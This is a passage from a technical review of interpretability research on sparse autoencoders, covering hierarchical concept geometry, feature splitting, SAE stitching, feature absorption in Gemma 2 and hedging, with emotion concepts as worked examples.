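None of the controls on either side covers this case. Similarity between siblings would be a better sign that a parent is natural. In Gemma, sibling concepts in WordNet had similar vectors, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling. But similarity between siblings doesn't show which concept is the parent. The perpendicular offset does distinguish parent from child, but it depends on word lists that already specify which concept includes which. So the tests show that Gemma's geometry is compatible with WordNet's hierarchy, but they do not recover the hierarchy from Gemma.

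The dispute also produced the only measurements of emotions in this framework. Golechha and colleagues found that joy words scored around zero on the sadness axis and objected that opposites should have negative scores. But $\ell_{\text{sadness}}$ measures whether a word belongs to the sadness list, and the theory predicts zero for every word outside it, including both joy words and unrelated words. Park pointed out that their plot contained no vector for joy and estimated one from their word lists. The cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68. By this test, neither emotion is the parent of the other, as expected.

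The similarity of 0.22 is positive, whereas the similarity between joy and sadness in Claude is negative. One likely reason is that whitening subtracts the mean of the whole vocabulary rather than the mean of the emotions, so whatever emotion words have in common remains in the vectors. The positive similarity could also come from something less interesting that the two lists share, such as many abstract nouns.

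### Where the geometry comes from, and whether it extends to other layers

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace the structure to the training text. They find that the closer two nouns are in WordNet, the more often they appear near each other, after correcting for how common each word is. The effect falls off roughly exponentially with distance. They then study word2vec, an older and much simpler method that learns word vectors from such co-occurrences. They prove that in an idealised tree, the main directions of variation separate broad branches before fine ones. For a small tree of organisms, one of the first directions separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

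The broad division dominates because many pairs of words on the same side of it occur together, whereas only a few pairs contribute to the division between birds and fish. Nava and Wyart found the predicted pattern in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's token vectors. They conclude that a model can acquire a hierarchical geometry without a mechanism specific to hierarchies. This agrees with Hollowell's finding that Gemma 2's fixed token vectors already contain much of the similarity between emotions. The model may still use the geometry. Distance in a tree is the same in both directions, so co-occurrence explains the grouping into branches better than the order along a branch.

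The theory applies only to the final layer, which seriously limits its use for emotions. Like the emotion trees, it concerns the word a model is about to produce, but a model can represent a character's grief in its middle layers while the next word is "the". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the method cannot handle names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player", and proposes linear maps for studying hierarchies in intermediate layers.

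The same geometry seems to exist in other layers. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between parent and child over layers and WordNet pairs, and about 0 between parent and offset. Siblings were also similar, but less than parent and child were, and their offsets pointed in partly opposite directions, as in the triangle of joy, sadness and anger. Offsets from an average must sum to zero, so the opposing offsets are weak evidence on their own. The similarity between siblings is more informative, because averaging unrelated concepts would not produce it.

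### Two ways to store a child

If the geometry is right, a sparse autoencoder can represent a joyful text at $(2, 1, 0)$ in two ways. It can activate a latent for emotion at strength 2 and a latent for the joy offset, $(0, 1, 0)$, at strength 1, or it can activate a single latent along the whole joy vector at strength $\sqrt5$. Both give the same reconstruction, but sparsity favours the single latent because it needs one active latent instead of two and lowers the sum of activations from 3 to about 2.24.

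Park and colleagues recommend the version with offsets. They argue that the full vectors for animal, mammal and bird overlap heavily and may be hard to disentangle, while the animal vector and the offsets separate cleanly. Their theory inspired the H-SAE, an autoencoder with a built-in hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) imposes the same geometry on a dictionary of image concepts instead of testing for it. It also proves that a hierarchy of depth $L$ with $b$ children per concept needs at least $L + b - 1$ dimensions. For depth 3 and six children per concept, the minimum is eight, far fewer than a language model has.

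An ordinary dictionary does not record whether it has stored the full joy vector or only the offset. Its decoder directions for emotion and joy have a cosine of 0.89 if it stores the full vector, like near-synonyms, and 0 if it stores the offset, like unrelated concepts. The test for which concept is more general also fails if every decoder direction has length one, as many SAEs require, because $p \cdot (c - p)$ and $c \cdot (p - c)$ are then equal. To use the test, one would first have to restore the lengths from the activations.

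The two versions also produce different activations. With the offset, the emotion latent fires on every joyful text, so its coverage of the joy latent is 100 per cent. With the full vector, the emotion latent may fire on none of them, so its coverage can fall to zero even though the network's own geometry is the same.

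## Feature splitting: when one broad latent becomes several narrow ones

An SAE can store joy along its full vector only if the dictionary has room for a joy latent. Take the triangle example again, in which joyful, sad and angry texts share an emotion component of length 2 and each kind adds an offset of length 1. If the three kinds of text are equally common, a dictionary could cover them in these ways:

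| Latents in the dictionary | Active per text | Squared error | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Joy, sadness, anger | 1 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Emotion and three offsets | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If there is room for only one latent, its best direction is the average of the vectors for joy, sadness and anger, which is the direction for emotion. If there is room for three, a separate latent for each emotion removes the remaining error, and each text still activates only one latent. Keeping the broad emotion latent and adding offsets for the specific emotions would be less sparse, because a text would activate more than one latent, so the broad latent disappears. Bricken and colleagues named this pattern feature splitting in 2023.

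The first dictionary has one emotion latent, and the second has three that point in roughly the same direction and divide the first latent's inputs among them. Each dictionary contains only one level of this apparent taxonomy. The researcher links the levels, and the parent is whichever latent comes from the smaller dictionary. *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) nevertheless treats splitting as "direct evidence of the underlying hierarchy represented in the model".

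### Why the latents get narrower

Some narrowing follows directly from adding latents to an SAE while the number active per token stays the same. If an SAE with $m$ latents has $L_0$ of them active on an average token, the average latent fires on a share $L_0/m$ of tokens. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs of different widths on the same layer of the smallest GPT-2 model. The one with 6,144 latents had 43.8 active per token, and the one with 98,304 had 43.9. The average latent therefore fired on about one token in 140 in the first SAE and one in 2,240 in the second, while the reconstruction error fell from 1.63 to 1.14.

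If $L_0$ stays constant, latents in a wider dictionary fire less often on average, whatever the data. A thresholded inclusion test always treats the rarer of two latents as the child, so latents from a wider dictionary will tend to look like children of latents from a narrower one.

The order in which latents split is also a poor guide to how general they are. A new latent reduces the total error by its average reduction per input times the number of inputs it covers. An SAE trained on obituaries would therefore probably gain a grief latent before a loneliness latent, while one trained on letters from students abroad might do the opposite, even for the same network.

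### From base64 to feature families

The original example of splitting concerns base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. In the dictionary with three, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text.

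At least one of these distinctions matters for the model's predictions. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token in base64 is never followed by another digit token. Accordingly, the digit latent supports digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters. A narrow dictionary would then summarise these features, with one latent for each cluster. But when they traced latents for mathematical and scientific text across the three widths, they found that latents merged as well as split, which made the structure "more complex than a tree". They linked two latents when their activations had a cosine similarity above about 0.4, a cut-off chosen partly to keep the graph readable.

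In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for hierarchy within a single dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings (one vector per text) of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Because TopK fixes the number of active latents, a broad latent can remain active beside narrower ones if no other latent would improve the reconstruction more.

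They built what they call feature families in four steps:

1. Keep the latents whose descriptions predict well when they fire, and count how often each pair fires on the same abstract.
2. Divide each count by how often one of the two latents fires, and discard pairs that score below 0.1.
3. Keep only the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop, and point each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one.
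4. Read off each family from its top latent downwards. Then remove the parents and repeat twice, to find smaller and overlapping families.

The median family had between five and seven members, depending on the dictionary. Between 23 and 41 per cent of latents belonged to a family whose shared description predicted its activity well. One astronomy family covered machine learning and included latents for neural networks, Gaussian processes and regression.

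The third step always makes a family tree-shaped, so that shape is not evidence of hierarchy. The 0.1 cut-off is also far looser than the 70 per cent coverage that Zhang and colleagues required. A better measure is the ratio of how often children fire with their parent to how often they fire with one another. The median ratio was between 7 and 12 in the astronomy dictionaries, but only 3.5, 2.4 and 1.2 in the computer science ones. At a ratio of 1.2, siblings fire together almost as often as parent and child do, which one would not expect of separate branches.

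Even the high ratios need to be compared with what chance would produce. If latents fired independently, the ratio would equal the parent's frequency divided by that of a typical child. The method always picks the more frequent latent as the parent, so this chance ratio is above 1, and a parent that fires eight times as often as its children would score 8.

### New latents and finer versions of old ones

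A larger SAE may also contain latents for things that the smaller one missed altogether. To distinguish these latents from split ones, Leask and Bussmann developed SAE stitching, which moves latents from one SAE into another and measures the change in reconstruction error. Adding a latent to the smaller SAE should lower the error if the latent carries new information, and raise it if the smaller SAE already represents the same content, because that content is then counted twice.

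In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an early report on the method, Bussmann and Leask added each latent of a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent one. They sorted these latents by the highest cosine similarity between each one's decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller SAE.

| Highest similarity to an old latent | Latents | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
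| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the error by almost 10 per cent. Exchanging old latents for their reconstruction counterparts mainly reduced the number of active latents, as expected from splitting. The novel latents are unlikely to be an accident of training. Shi and colleagues point to a control in which Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of 3,072 latents from different random starts. In that control, 94 per cent of the latents in the first SAE had a counterpart in the second above the same cut-off.

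The cut-off is rough, and Bussmann and Leask call it somewhat arbitrary. Nearly a third of the reconstruction latents still lowered the error, so they also carried some new information. For the Gemma 2 SAEs, Leask and colleagues changed the cut-off to 0.4.

Even so, about 43 per cent of the latents in the larger SAE have no plausible parent in the smaller one, which is a problem for taxonomies that link latents across SAEs of different widths. One such latent fires on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note".

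A method that assigns every latent to its nearest predecessor will therefore invent links. O'Neill and colleagues used such a method across three dictionaries and found that it grouped Luminous Blue Variables (a type of star) with Lyman Break Galaxies and Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models of the universe. They suspect that the link is only the similarity of the abbreviations LBV, LBG and LTB. They also matched latents in the smallest dictionary to those in the largest in two ways, directly and by way of the middle one. In a clean taxonomy both routes would lead to the same descendants, but apart from some very small groups, the two sets usually overlapped by 60 per cent or less. (Their dictionaries also differed in the number of active latents, so width may not be the only cause.)

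### Composition

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once. Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain how this can happen. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to represent a blue square. A wider dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and needs only one. Sparsity favours the wider dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

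Between these two dictionaries, "blue" appears to split into blue circle, blue square and blue triangle, while "square" appears to split by colour. Each link is a true inclusion, since every blue square is blue. But any two properties that can occur together produce such links, so the links are not evidence of how the network organises colours.

The same mistake is easy to make with emotions. Suppose a sadness latent splits into one for first-person sadness ("I miss him") and one for third-person sadness ("she misses him"). Both fire on subsets of the sad texts, just as latents for grief and loneliness would. But the first-person and third-person latents differ only in grammar, and the same difference would divide joy and anger too.

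This suggests a test. Let $m$ be the average activation over texts of a given type. If grammatical person is a separate feature that the network simply adds to emotion, then

$$m_{\text{sad, first}} - m_{\text{sad, third}} \;\approx\; m_{\text{joyful, first}} - m_{\text{joyful, third}} .$$

The difference between grief and loneliness has no obvious counterpart among joyful texts, but the difference between grief and sadness in general might point in the same direction as the difference between neutral texts that mention a loss and neutral texts that do not. If it does, the network represents grief as sadness plus loss. A grief latent would then be a composition too, whether or not psychologists consider grief a kind of sadness.

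Many latents in real dictionaries may combine simpler features. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one dictionary that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Smaller dictionaries tended to have latents for the word alone or the context alone. Bricken and colleagues argue that the finer latents reflect real differences in next-word prediction, because "the" is more likely to precede "denominator" in mathematical prose and "dataset" in writing on machine learning.

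That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model has only one layer, so a latent's direct effect on the next-token scores is almost a linear function of its decoder direction. If a latent's direction is the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for machine learning, its effect is the sum of their effects, and both raise the score for "dataset". The prediction would look specific even if the network had no separate feature for the combination.

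### Splitting a latent into parts

If latents in wide dictionaries are compositions, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. They trained one with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It used an average of about four of its latents, called meta-latents, for each direction and explained 55 per cent of the variance.

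| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports activities, words starting with R, Ireland, sports leagues |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

To check such decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the right latent from five. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled latents in ordinary SAEs of about the same width. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar ones from such an SAE and retrained only the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

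These parts are not levels of a taxonomy. Every mention of Einstein's name starts with a capital E, so inclusion holds, but Einstein is not a kind of capital E. In a tree, only one of the six could be his parent, and a graph that kept all six links would mix professions, nationality and spelling.

The meta-latents may not be the network's own features either. A meta-SAE is trained to be sparse, just like an ordinary SAE, so its latents could also be compositions, and they would probably differ at another width. Shi and colleagues add that it reconstructs only decoder directions, without testing activations or the effects of interventions. The 45 per cent of the variance it leaves unexplained could include whatever makes a latent more than the sum of its parts. Still, the experiment makes it hard to believe that wide dictionaries approach the "true features" of the 2023 conjecture, and for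 coloured shapes the narrower dictionary matches the network better.

### Splits in data without levels

Composition at least starts from real features. A sparse autoencoder can also prefer many latents where the data has only two features and no levels at all. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) demonstrates this with artificial activations in 100 dimensions:

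$$x = \pm\mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert \mu \rVert = 2, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{100}) .$$

A coin flip decides the sign of $\mu$, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise of equal size in every direction. Ideally, the dictionary would have one latent along $\mu$ and another along $-\mu$, since only the sign distinguishes the two groups of points, and it can be read correctly more than 95 per cent of the time.

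But Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary of 1,000 latents built at random does better on the training objective than the best two-latent dictionary, with a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty for every penalty weight up to about 7. This is probably because of the noise, whose expected squared length is 100, compared with 4 for $\mu$. Two latents on a single line leave at least 99 of that 100 unexplained, and a thousand latents in random directions can reconstruct some of that remainder. If someone compared the two dictionaries, each broad latent would appear to have split into hundreds of narrow ones.

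This is an extreme case, because almost all of the data is noise. It also concerns the solution the objective favours, which training does not always reach. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) raises this complication for a similar experiment on known features. But something similar seems to happen in a real model. Shi and colleagues describe a result from the same 2024 paper about a yes-or-no property in GPT-2 concerning the order of two names in a sentence. An SAE spread this property over at least ten latents, which fired on small and mostly separate sets of prompts with no recognisable theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play distinct roles in the model.

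### What a split reveals about the model

A split is evidence that the activations for the broad latent's inputs differ enough for extra latents to reduce the SAE's loss. If the narrow latents also have clear meanings, training the model probably created some of that structure. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on their model with its weights shuffled, many latents fired on single tokens, but the others fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts. They did not compare SAEs of different widths in this control, so it is stronger evidence that individual latents are meaningful than that the links between broad and narrow latents are.

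The number of children, the order in which they appear and the width at which a parent disappears all depend on the dictionary and the text used to train it. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise choosing a width to suit the task. If a sadness latent splits in two, evidence from outside the dictionary is therefore still needed to claim that the network has two kinds of sadness.

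Steering could provide some evidence that a split reflects a distinction the model uses. If adding the grief direction makes a model write about bereavement and adding the loneliness direction makes it write about isolation, the distinction affects its output. To show that both belong under sadness, researchers would also need to find a direction that is active on both kinds of text and makes the output sadder without favouring either. A latent for that direction would be most useful in the same dictionary as its children, where researchers could directly measure how often it fires on their inputs. Training for sparsity discourages this arrangement, because the general latent would have to fire alongside its children. *A is for Absorption* reports that even when a general latent survives, it may fail to fire on some of its children's inputs.

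## Feature absorption: why sparsity hides the general concept

A general latent is still useful when its concept often occurs without any of the child concepts that have their own latents. Many sad texts have nothing to do with grief, for example, so a dictionary with a grief latent also needs a sadness latent to represent them. But sparsity can keep the sadness latent from firing on texts about grief, a pattern that *A is for Absorption* named feature absorption. This misleads a search for hierarchies, because the parent and child latents never fire together even when the child concept never occurs without its parent.

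### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose a parent concept has the direction $w_1$ and its child adds $w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The child never occurs without the parent, so every activation is $0$, $w_1$ or $w_1 + w_2$. For example, the parent could be sadness, and $w_2$ could be whatever grief adds to it. The proportions below are not measurements of emotions.

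A faithful dictionary has the decoder directions $w_1$ and $w_2$. An absorbing dictionary has $w_1$ and $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt2$, so its grief latent points along the whole grief vector. The last two columns give the activations of the sadness and grief latents, in that order.

| Text | Share of texts | Activation | Faithful | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sad | 75% | $0$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Sad, no grief | 20% | $w_1$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
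| Grieving | 5% | $w_1 + w_2$ | 1, 1 | 0, $\sqrt2$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so only their sparsity differs:

$$L_0:\quad 0.20 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30 \quad\text{against}\quad 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25,$$

$$L_1:\quad 0.20 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30 \quad\text{against}\quad 0.20 + 0.05\sqrt2 \approx 0.27 .$$

An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce the absorbing pattern. With the encoder row $w_1 - w_2$, the sadness latent has a score of 1 on a sad text without grief and $1 - 1 = 0$ on a sad text with grief. With the row $\sqrt2\, w_2$, the grief latent has a score of 0 on the first text and $\sqrt2$ on the second.

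Training can also reach this solution gradually. *A is for Absorption* proves this for a family of dictionaries with a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1, in which the parent's encoder row is $w_1 - \delta w_2$ and the child's decoder direction is $w_2 + \delta w_1$. Every dictionary in the family reconstructs perfectly. On a text with both concepts, the parent latent has activation $1 - \delta$ and the child latent has activation 1, so their sum falls steadily from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ grows. The proof exaggerates the saving, because it lets the child's decoder direction grow to length $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ at no cost. If we multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction, as Templeton and colleagues do, the penalty on such a text is

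$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2} ,$$

which still falls the whole way, from 2 to about 1.41.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this family, so it does not establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs. For perfect reconstruction, a short argument shows that the best dictionary does absorb in this example. If every decoder direction has length one and there is no bias, the triangle inequality gives $\lVert x \rVert \le \sum_i f_i$. The sum reaches this minimum only if every active latent's decoder direction points exactly along $x$. The absorbing dictionary reaches the minimum on all three kinds of text, while the faithful one exceeds it on grieving texts. More thorough training would therefore not remove absorption.

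In the faithful dictionary, the sadness latent fires on every input where the grief latent fires, but in the absorbing one it fires on none of them. Counting how often the two fire together in the absorbing dictionary would therefore make sadness and grief look mutually exclusive.

The decoder directions still show that the two latents are related. Their cosine is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, compared with 0 in the faithful dictionary, but the cosine cannot identify the parent. *A is for Absorption* suggests looking for latents whose encoder and decoder differ, but in this example the encoder row and decoder direction have a cosine of 0.71 for both latents, so the mismatch does not identify the parent either. We can identify it by using the strength of the activations. Multiplying the decoder directions by the activations 1 and $\sqrt2$ gives $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$, and Park and colleagues' test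 of perpendicular offsets then identifies the first as the parent.

In practice, the cosine between the parent and child decoder directions may be much smaller. If grief adds a component of length $c$ instead of 1, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1 + c^2}$, and absorption lowers the sum of activations on a grieving text by $1 + c - \sqrt{1 + c^2}$. As $c$ rises from 1 to 8, the cosine falls from 0.71 to 0.12 and the reduction grows from 0.59 to 0.94. So the more a child adds to its parent, the more strongly the sparsity penalty favors absorption, and the harder absorption is to detect from the decoder directions.

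### Partial absorption

The researchers confirmed the basic pattern by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with four latents on artificial activations, which were sums of four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present 25 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. When the features were independent, each latent matched one of them. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the latents for those two features showed the absorbing pattern, while the other two latents still matched their features. Absorption also occurred in a slightly larger example with a BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on activations. Here absorption improves reconstruction, because a latent that the SAE no longer needs for one feature can represent another.

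Real features vary in strength, and a single absorbing latent cannot adjust the amounts of parent and child separately. The researchers tested this by letting the parent's strength vary around 1 while the child's stayed fixed. When the child was present, the parent latent fired at 0.22 for a parent strength of 1, at 0.12 for 0.9, and not at all for 0.75. These numbers imply that the child latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent's component each time and the parent latent added any remainder. This is soft absorption, which researchers have since measured in trained dictionaries. It can mislead a coverage test in the other direction, because the sadness latent would count as active on many grieving texts while supplying only a small part of their sadness.

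Exceptions to the hierarchy also reduce absorption. In another run, the child occurred without its parent 5 per cent of the time. The parent latent fired at 0.67 alongside the child, compared with 1.00 on its own, so the child latent supplied about a third of the parent. The child latent also added roughly 0.3 of the parent's direction to inputs where the parent was absent. If some grief is not sad, as Rosch's account of categories would suggest, such a grief latent would add a little sadness to the reconstruction of every grieving text, including texts that are not sad.

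### First letters in Gemma 2

The best evidence from a real model concerns spelling, where the correct parent of every token is known. *A is for Absorption* gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples followed by a new token and asked for its first letter. It trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at that token. In each Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, it picked the latent whose encoder row was most similar to each letter's probe.

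None of the dictionaries matched the probes. When few latents were active per token, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many tokens with the right one. When many were active, the letter latents missed fewer tokens but fired more often on the wrong letter.

One latent in layer 3 detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but does not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

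The researchers then tested whether the model uses this component. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent before ablating it. So in this dictionary, the model's answer depends on a latent that most people would label with a word rather than a letter.

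To count such cases, the researchers followed four steps for each letter:

1. Find the latent that best predicts the letter, and add further latents as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as one latent for capital "L" and one for lower-case "l".
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
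3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those tokens. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.
4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of the letter's tokens that the probe identifies.

The average absorption rate reached about 0.35 in the worst cases. It was higher in dictionaries that were wider or had fewer active latents per token, and showed no obvious pattern across layers. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including some TopK SAEs.

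These rates probably understate the problem for spelling, because the count leaves out tokens where several latents share the absorbed letter or where the letter latent still fires weakly. But Shi and colleagues note that the researchers set the thresholds by hand and did not estimate how often the method miscounts a token. The researchers report that nearby thresholds give similar results. The method also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

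These results don't give an absorption rate for emotions. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the parent and child nest perfectly, and thousands of tokens can have their own latents that absorb a letter. Emotions may nest less strictly and have fewer children. But even moderate absorption would matter when editing a model's behavior. The researchers tried to change the letter that Gemma gave by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked completely for some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption is a likely reason, since a latent for the whole word would still supply the original letter. Switching off a sadness latent might similarly leave the sadness in texts about grief untouched.

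### Why nested latents are unstable

The proof in *A is for Absorption* assumes perpendicular features of fixed strength. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that hold for any data. Dorrell studies an idealised SAE that minimises squared error plus an $L_1$ penalty, with decoder directions of length one and no encoder to restrict the activations.

A simple case conveys the argument. Suppose that a parent latent with direction $d_1$ is active whenever a child latent with direction $d_2$ is, and let $\theta$ be the angle between these directions. On some input, the parent's activation is $a$ and the child's is $b$. For a small $\varepsilon$, we can reduce the parent's activation and move the same amount into the child's direction without changing the reconstruction:

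$$(a - \varepsilon b)\, d_1 + b\,(d_2 + \varepsilon d_1) = a\, d_1 + b\, d_2 .$$

This saves $\varepsilon b$ on the parent's activation. The child's direction gets longer by about $\varepsilon \cos\theta$, which costs $\varepsilon b \cos\theta$. The penalty therefore changes by about

$$-\varepsilon b\,(1 - \cos\theta) ,$$

a reduction unless the two latents point in exactly the same direction. The change is always possible while the parent latent has some activation to give up. A dictionary with strictly nested latents therefore cannot be optimal, whatever the angle between them.

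For a pair of latents, Dorrell's general condition uses the second latent's activation, shifted to have mean zero and scaled so that its lowest value is −1. At an optimum, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range these values cover when the first latent is inactive. In the faithful dictionary for sadness and grief, the grief latent is never active when the sadness latent is inactive, so the range is the single value −1. The condition fails because $-\cos\theta$ is 0. In the absorbing dictionary, the grief latent is active on some inputs where the sadness latent is inactive, so the range extends from −1 to 19 and includes the value of $-\cos\theta$, which is −0.71. The condition also holds with the latents exchanged, where the range is from −1 to 4.

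On this account, splitting and absorption solve the same problem by replacing nested latents with mutually exclusive ones. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories covers whatever the others leave out. The latent that appears to stand for sadness would then stand only for the kinds of sadness that have no latent of their own.

If the grief latent fires on texts without sadness, even as a rare exception, the range in the faithful dictionary becomes wide enough to include 0. This condition is necessary for the faithful pair to be stable, but not sufficient. The artificial example with 5 per cent exceptions still showed partial absorption.

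Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small, using English web text like the SAE's training data, and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. He did find violations when he ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia or on computer code, and they tended to involve nested latents. For example, a latent that fires on French loan words in English text fired widely on French text, including every time a latent for "as" or "like" fired. So two latents can form a perfect parent and child just because a researcher ran the SAE on text unlike its training data.

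On familiar text, a search for strictly nested latents should find almost nothing, however hierarchical the network's own features are. The search is less informative about looser hierarchies, because it excludes any child latent that fires without its parent on even a few tokens. There could still be many pairs in which the parent fires on 95 per cent of the child's tokens.

### Collapse into a shared direction

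*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for almost the reverse outcome, which also results from sparsity. There, the dictionary replaces the separate latents for child concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, with one latent for their parent, fruit.

Their model has several children active at once. Each child has the vector $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared direction, $r_i$ is the child's own perpendicular direction and $\alpha$ is the size of its distinctive part. With $k$ active children, the activation is

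$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i} r_i .$$

If each active latent costs $\lambda$, representing the children separately costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. A single latent along $v$ costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is therefore at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1} .$$

For $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, this boundary is 0.50 with two active children and about 0.31 with five. With one active child there is no boundary, because the child's own latent incurs the same penalty as the shared one and leaves no error. This kind of collapse would therefore never lower the loss on a text that expressed only grief, but it might on one that mixed grief, guilt and loneliness.

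The formula compares only these two dictionaries. A wide dictionary could have a separate latent for each combination of children, which would incur a penalty of $\lambda$ and leave no error, so it would do better than both. In artificial data, the predicted boundary was within 15 per cent of the observed one in all 30 settings, but this check calculated the loss of the same two strategies for each sample, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. A better test used TopK SAEs trained on such data, and the change occurred within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionary kept a parent latent together with latents for the children's distinctive parts.

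Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested a real model, the small open language model Pythia-160m, using families of nouns from WordNet. Their first, preregistered measure had a correlation of +0.41 with the predicted boundary, but success required −0.6 or lower. They traced this failure to differences in family size and developed a new measure, which compares how closely the dictionary's decoder directions match the parent and the children. They chose this measure using 50 families, then tested it unchanged on new ones. The correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and families with randomly exchanged children did not reproduce them.

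The new families make this a real test, but the researchers used a different version of the measure at each layer and studied only one model. Adding the parent's direction to the activations had the same median effect on the model's output as adding a child's direction. The results support a link between how distinct the children are and how the dictionary represents their family, but they do not distinguish the parent from its children.

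### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Wider dictionaries absorb more, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that narrow ones produce a different error. If two features are correlated and the dictionary has a latent for only one of them, that latent mixes in part of the other.

Their simplest example uses the same proportions as the sadness and grief table, but the SAE has only one latent. One would like it to represent the parent alone. Instead, its direction contains about a quarter as much of the child's component as of the parent's. We can check this figure by calculating the single direction through zero that reconstructs the data best. It is the main eigenvector of

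$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the first diagonal entry is the probability of the parent and the other three are the probability of the child. The eigenvector is proportional to $w_1 + 0.24\, w_2$. A latent along $w_1$ would leave an average squared error of 0.050, and this mixture leaves 0.038. It reconstructs sad texts without grief slightly worse and grieving texts much better.

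Hedging therefore results from reconstruction, unlike absorption, which results from sparsity. A stronger $L_1$ penalty doesn't prevent the mixture in a strict hierarchy, because the child occurs only where the latent is already active. Dorrell's conditions give the same result. If a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, an optimal dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two features are perpendicular.

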